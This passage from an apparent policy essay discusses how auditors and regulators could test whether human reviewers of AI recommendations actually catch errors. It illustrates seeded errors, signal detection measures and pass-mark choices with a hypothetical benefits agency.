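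The questions closest to testing oversight come under Article 13, on transparency. They cover how the provider verifies that recruiters interpret the output correctly, and how often it tests whether they can. One suggested method is a survey after deployment, but a survey would probably not have revealed the knee-scan clinicians' over-reliance.

The UK regulator's guidance for auditors has a similar gap. The ICO's *Human review* expects organisations to log overrides with reasons and give reviewers a manageable caseload. It mentions target accuracy rates, but these apply to the AI system. It lists "mystery shopping" only as an option. In this test, someone deliberately supplies misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful.

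Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by adding a trial when a checklist gives no clear result. But a sham review can also produce a clear result on a checklist. A regulator should therefore also select some organisations for trials at random, and others because their reviewers have strong incentives to approve.

### Separating skill from readiness to override

A trial should measure both the catch rate and the false override rate, because neither means much alone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example from memory research. Someone studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says they recognise every one. They may have an excellent memory, or they may say yes to any face, and only a test that includes new faces can show which. Similarly, a case handler who rejected every recommendation unread would get a perfect score on a test that contained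 only incorrect recommendations.

Signal detection theory deals with this problem. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs. The theory assumes that each file gives the reviewer a stronger or weaker impression that the recommendation is wrong, and that the reviewer overrides the recommendation if the impression is strong enough. Skill is how well these impressions separate wrong recommendations from correct ones. Readiness to override is how weak an impression the reviewer will act on.

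The usual measure of skill is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer overrides correct recommendations at the same rate as wrong ones.

Suppose the agency could have either of two teams review its 10,000 monthly recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. One team is careful but occasionally overrides a correct recommendation, and the other overrides recommendations almost at random.

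| | Careful team | Near-random team |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 70% | 5% |
| False override rate | 1% | 2.3% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 140 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations spoiled | 98 | 225 |
| Override rate | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 158 | 415 |
| d′ | 2.9 | 0.35 |

An auditor who knew only the override rate could not tell the teams apart, even though, compared with the AI alone, the careful team reduces wrong decisions by 42 a month and the near-random team increases them by 215.

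Agreement rates have the same weakness, because they are 100% minus the override rate. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool, but says it also raises questions about whether the officers used their own judgement. Both of the agency's teams agree with their system even more often, in about 97.6% of cases.

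Guidance that warns against too much agreement has to allow for this. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), regulators had advised that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation. An auditor applying that advice has to check whether reviewers examined each case before agreeing.

A high d′ does not determine how readily a reviewer should override the AI. The next table compares three equally skilled teams, each with a d′ of about 2.85.

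| | Slow to override | Careful team from above | Quick to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| False override rate | 0.2% | 1% | 3.5% |
| Errors missed | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Errors introduced | 21 | 98 | 341 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 121 | 158 | 371 |

The team that is quick to override has the highest catch rate but also leaves far more wrong decisions than any other team. A legal target based only on the catch rate would favour that team. The agency's functional clause avoids this by also requiring review to correct more errors than it introduces.

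The formula for d′ fails if a reviewer catches every error or never overrides a correct output, because z has no value at 100% or 0%. The usual remedy is to count half a mistake where the reviewer made none, so zero false overrides in 100 correct files becomes a rate of 0.5%. The formula also assumes that reviewers' impressions vary as much for wrong outputs as for correct ones, which is often untrue. If reviewers also rate their confidence, an auditor can instead use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require this assumption. The numbers of errors corrected and introduced will be easier to explain in court than either measure.

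### A test for the benefits agency

The agency could test its reviewers in six steps:

1. Define an error. Here, a recommendation is wrong if it refuses a benefit to someone who is legally entitled to it, or grants one to someone who isn't.
2. Seed known errors among the real files. They should resemble the current system's mistakes, and include wrong grants, wrong refusals and claims from every large group of claimants.
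3. Fix the number of seeds, the length of the test and the pass mark in advance, so that nobody can stop the test when the score happens to look good.
4. Test the usual case handlers at their normal workload.
5. Compare the decisions after review with those the AI would have made alone.
6. Repeat the test after each system update, and whenever the workload changes.

Errors should be about as rare in the test as in ordinary work, because people miss a larger share of them when they are rare. A separate exercise with 100 errors, at the agency's usual error rate of 2%, would need 5,000 files and 500 hours of careful reading. Adding 100 seeded errors to a month's real files takes only ten more hours of reading and raises the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to about 3%.

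Seeds measure the catch rate but not the false override rate. To estimate the false override rate, the auditor can use the real files that case handlers overrode, since these include every false override. The careful team overrides about 240 files a month. An official who isn't told what the system recommended or what the case handler decided could decide them all again in about 60 hours, if each claim takes 15 minutes without AI. Missed errors are much harder to find this way because they are scattered among more than 9,700 approved files.

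The whole test would therefore take about 70 hours, plus time to prepare the seeds, while careful checking takes 1,000 hours a month. Trials need not be as expensive as Langer and colleagues fear, at least where files have a clear right answer and an organisation handles thousands of them.

The agency can compare case handlers' decisions with the AI's own recommendations without a second group of reviewers, because the system's log already records what the AI recommended for each file. To test whether case handlers do better with the AI than without it, or which of two screen designs works better, the agency would have to assign files to different groups at random.

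Seeded errors may be easier to catch than real ones. To check this, the auditor could have an official decide 400 of the 1,000 files in which the system is least confident. These files would contain about 60 real errors and take 100 hours to decide. If case handlers had caught 70% of the seeded errors but only 30% of these real ones, the test would have overstated how well they catch real errors.

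After an AI system is updated, human oversight can fail a test it previously passed, even if the reviewers work as before. If the new version makes fewer errors, the reviewers' false overrides may outnumber their corrections. Seeded errors based on the old version's mistakes might also miss the new version's weaknesses. Langer and colleagues regard how often to test as an open question, and mention staff changes as another possible reason to repeat a test.

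### How many seeded errors are enough

If case handlers catch 70 of 100 seeded errors, their true catch rate may be somewhat higher or lower than 70%, because they could have caught a different number in another set of 100. A simple 95% interval for the true rate is p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p)/n), where p is the share they caught and n is the number of seeded errors.

| Seeded errors | 95% interval if reviewers catch 70% |
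|---|---|
| 50 | 57% to 83% |
| 100 | 61% to 79% |
| 200 | 64% to 76% |
| 400 | 66% to 74% |

The agency's functional clause requires a catch rate of at least 50%. With 100 seeds, a score of 60 or more puts the whole interval above 50%, and a score of 40 or less puts it all below. Any score in between is inconclusive, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator has to prove a breach, it will probably fail against an agency that scores 45. If the agency has to prove compliance, for example to earn an exemption from a workload limit, a score of 55 is not enough.

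The formula treats each seed as an independent trial, so it may understate the uncertainty about the team if one case handler reads nothing and the others read carefully. The test also gives only a rough estimate for each individual. Seven case handlers would get about 14 seeds each, and someone who caught ten of them could have a true catch rate from roughly 48% to 95%.

A small firm that makes 50 decisions a month with AI would need about one file in seven to be a seed to collect 100 results within a year. Its provider could pool results from many such customers, but that would test the system's design more than any one firm's working conditions.

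### Other evidence and how to game it

A catch rate measures a team's performance over a period, so it cannot show whether anyone read a particular claimant's file. A court reviewing one refusal, or an auditor who cannot run a test, has to rely on records. But people who know which records matter can change their behaviour to make those records look good.

| Evidence | What it can show | How to game it |
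|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Decisions too fast for anyone to have read the file | Leave the file open and do something else |
| Variation between reviewers | Someone who overrides far more or less often than colleagues | Agree on a normal number of overrides |
| Results of appeals | Errors that got past a reviewer | Discourage appeals, or settle strong cases before a ruling |
| Logs of information opened | Whether the reviewer opened the decisive document | Open every document and close it again |

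Variation between reviewers is informative only if they receive similar files. If the agency shared its files at random among seven equally careful case handlers, each would make about 34 overrides a month, usually between 23 and 45. A case handler with only three would then warrant a closer look, but three might be the right number for someone who handled only the simplest claims.

Appeals mostly reveal wrong refusals, because people who wrongly receive a benefit have no reason to appeal. A fall in successful appeals may mean that reviewers have improved, or that fewer claimants know how to appeal.

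These records are generally better evidence that a review was inadequate than that it was careful. Combining them with seeded errors makes them harder to game and more useful. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. If a case handler misses a seeded error that a payslip would have revealed, the log can help the auditor tell which of these went wrong. If the payslip was missing from the screen, the provider may need to change the display. If the case handler opened it and still approved the recommendation, training may help. If they never opened it, the auditor should look at the hourly target and what case handlers gain by reading the documents.

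### Proposals and official tests

While the AI Act was still a draft, *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) proposed making tests of human oversight compulsory for every high-risk use. The tests would be part of the conformity assessment, which checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements. In their simplest form, they would compare outcomes under human oversight with those that would have occurred without it.

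Walter also wanted the tests to examine whether feedback on past decisions helps reviewers. In an online experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter, explaining a biased algorithm helped more people notice the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback improved both their detection of the bias and their decisions. Walter expects feedback to work best where the task, the algorithm and the reviewers stay the same, so frequent system updates could make it less useful.

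An article in The Parliament Magazine made a similar proposal and asked for randomised controlled trials. After a failed test, Walter's paper proposes limiting or prohibiting reliance on human oversight, while the article proposes keeping a system out of use in its current form if people could not prevent its biases. At the agency, dismissing the near-random team would cut wrong decisions from 415 a month to 200, but nobody would check for the remaining 200. The article's approach protects claimants better unless the AI is good enough to run alone.

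Article 14 as adopted requires neither kind of test. A test during conformity assessment, like the FDA's usability tests, would normally take place before the product was in use, so it could not show how the agency's staff work under its targets. A legislature that adopts the proposal should therefore require a second test from the deployer.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment on biased AI advice comes close to what Walter proposed. It made the kind of comparison a compliance test needs, but it used an artificial task and did not assess any organisation's compliance.

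In its recruitment work, the ICO judged real employers using evidence of how managers treated the scores. Employers could not consistently show how they had reduced the risk that managers would rely too much on scores when there were many applications. The ICO did not need a catch rate to conclude this, because the legal question was whether human involvement was meaningful. Its method can identify a review that barely happened, but would be less useful for judging one that is sincere but ineffective.

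Aviation security rules require airports to record how each baggage screener responds to false images. For automated decisions, the EDPS only recommends regular external audits of both the people and the technology, and suggests using simulated anomalies to check reviewers' attention.

### Who sets the pass mark

Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify its arrangements in hindsight as the best possible. Someone other than the deployer should therefore set the pass mark before the test.

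Whoever sets the standard has to decide how much the law requires. Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of effectiveness. At the lowest, a person can take over when the system fails. At the next, the person identifies wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. At the highest, people and AI together do better than either would alone. The careful team does better than the agency's AI alone, but it reaches the highest level only if it also makes fewer errors than case handlers do without AI. A law that requires only "effective" oversight leaves the auditor to choose among these levels.

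The pass mark also depends on which errors do more harm. Suppose the errors reviewers miss are wrong refusals and the errors they introduce are wrong payments. If both are equally harmful, the team that is slow to override does best. If a wrong refusal is between about two and eight times as harmful as a wrong payment, the careful team does best. If it is more than about eight times as harmful, the team that is quick to override does best.

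That weighting is a political choice, so the legislature should make it by setting limits for both kinds of error. Engineers and psychologists can then decide how many seeds a test needs and how to disguise them.

### Cases with no known right answer

Testing oversight with seeded errors requires someone to know the right answer. An agency usually knows whether a claimant's income is below a legal limit, but whether the claimant has made a "reasonable" effort to find work may be a matter of judgement. Hiring decisions are harder still to test this way, because nobody can observe how a rejected candidate would have done the job.

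For questions of judgement, several experienced officials could independently decide the same past claims. Suppose three officials reviewed 300 claims and agreed on 240. The auditor could build seeded errors from only those 240. This would give the test a defensible answer key but exclude the hardest claims, so the result would probably overstate how well case handlers perform on ordinary files. The officials could also share a prejudice, and their agreement would then make prejudiced decisions look correct.

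An auditor can also test whether reviewers correct discriminatory recommendations. The auditor prepares two job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, attaches a favourable recommendation to one and an unfavourable recommendation to the other, and gives them to different reviewers. The two applications should receive the same treatment, so the auditor doesn't need to know whether the applicant deserves the job. The auditor needs many pairs to distinguish a failure to correct bias from ordinary disagreement between reviewers.

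Research on how well people recognise discrimination is at an early stage. Jakob (2026), in *Detecting Gender Discrimination*, describes a first step towards using signal detection theory to analyse data on such judgements, rather than only as a way of thinking about them. Even with good measurements, researchers would still have to choose which definition of fairness to test. Langer and colleagues note that no system can satisfy every definition at once, so a reviewer could pass under one and fail under another.

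If the law does not choose a definition, or experienced officials cannot agree on most cases, a required catch rate would seem more precise than it is. The drafter would do better to require things an auditor can check without knowing the correct decision in each case, such as enough time per case, access to the evidence, and an appeal to someone who has not seen the machine's recommendation.
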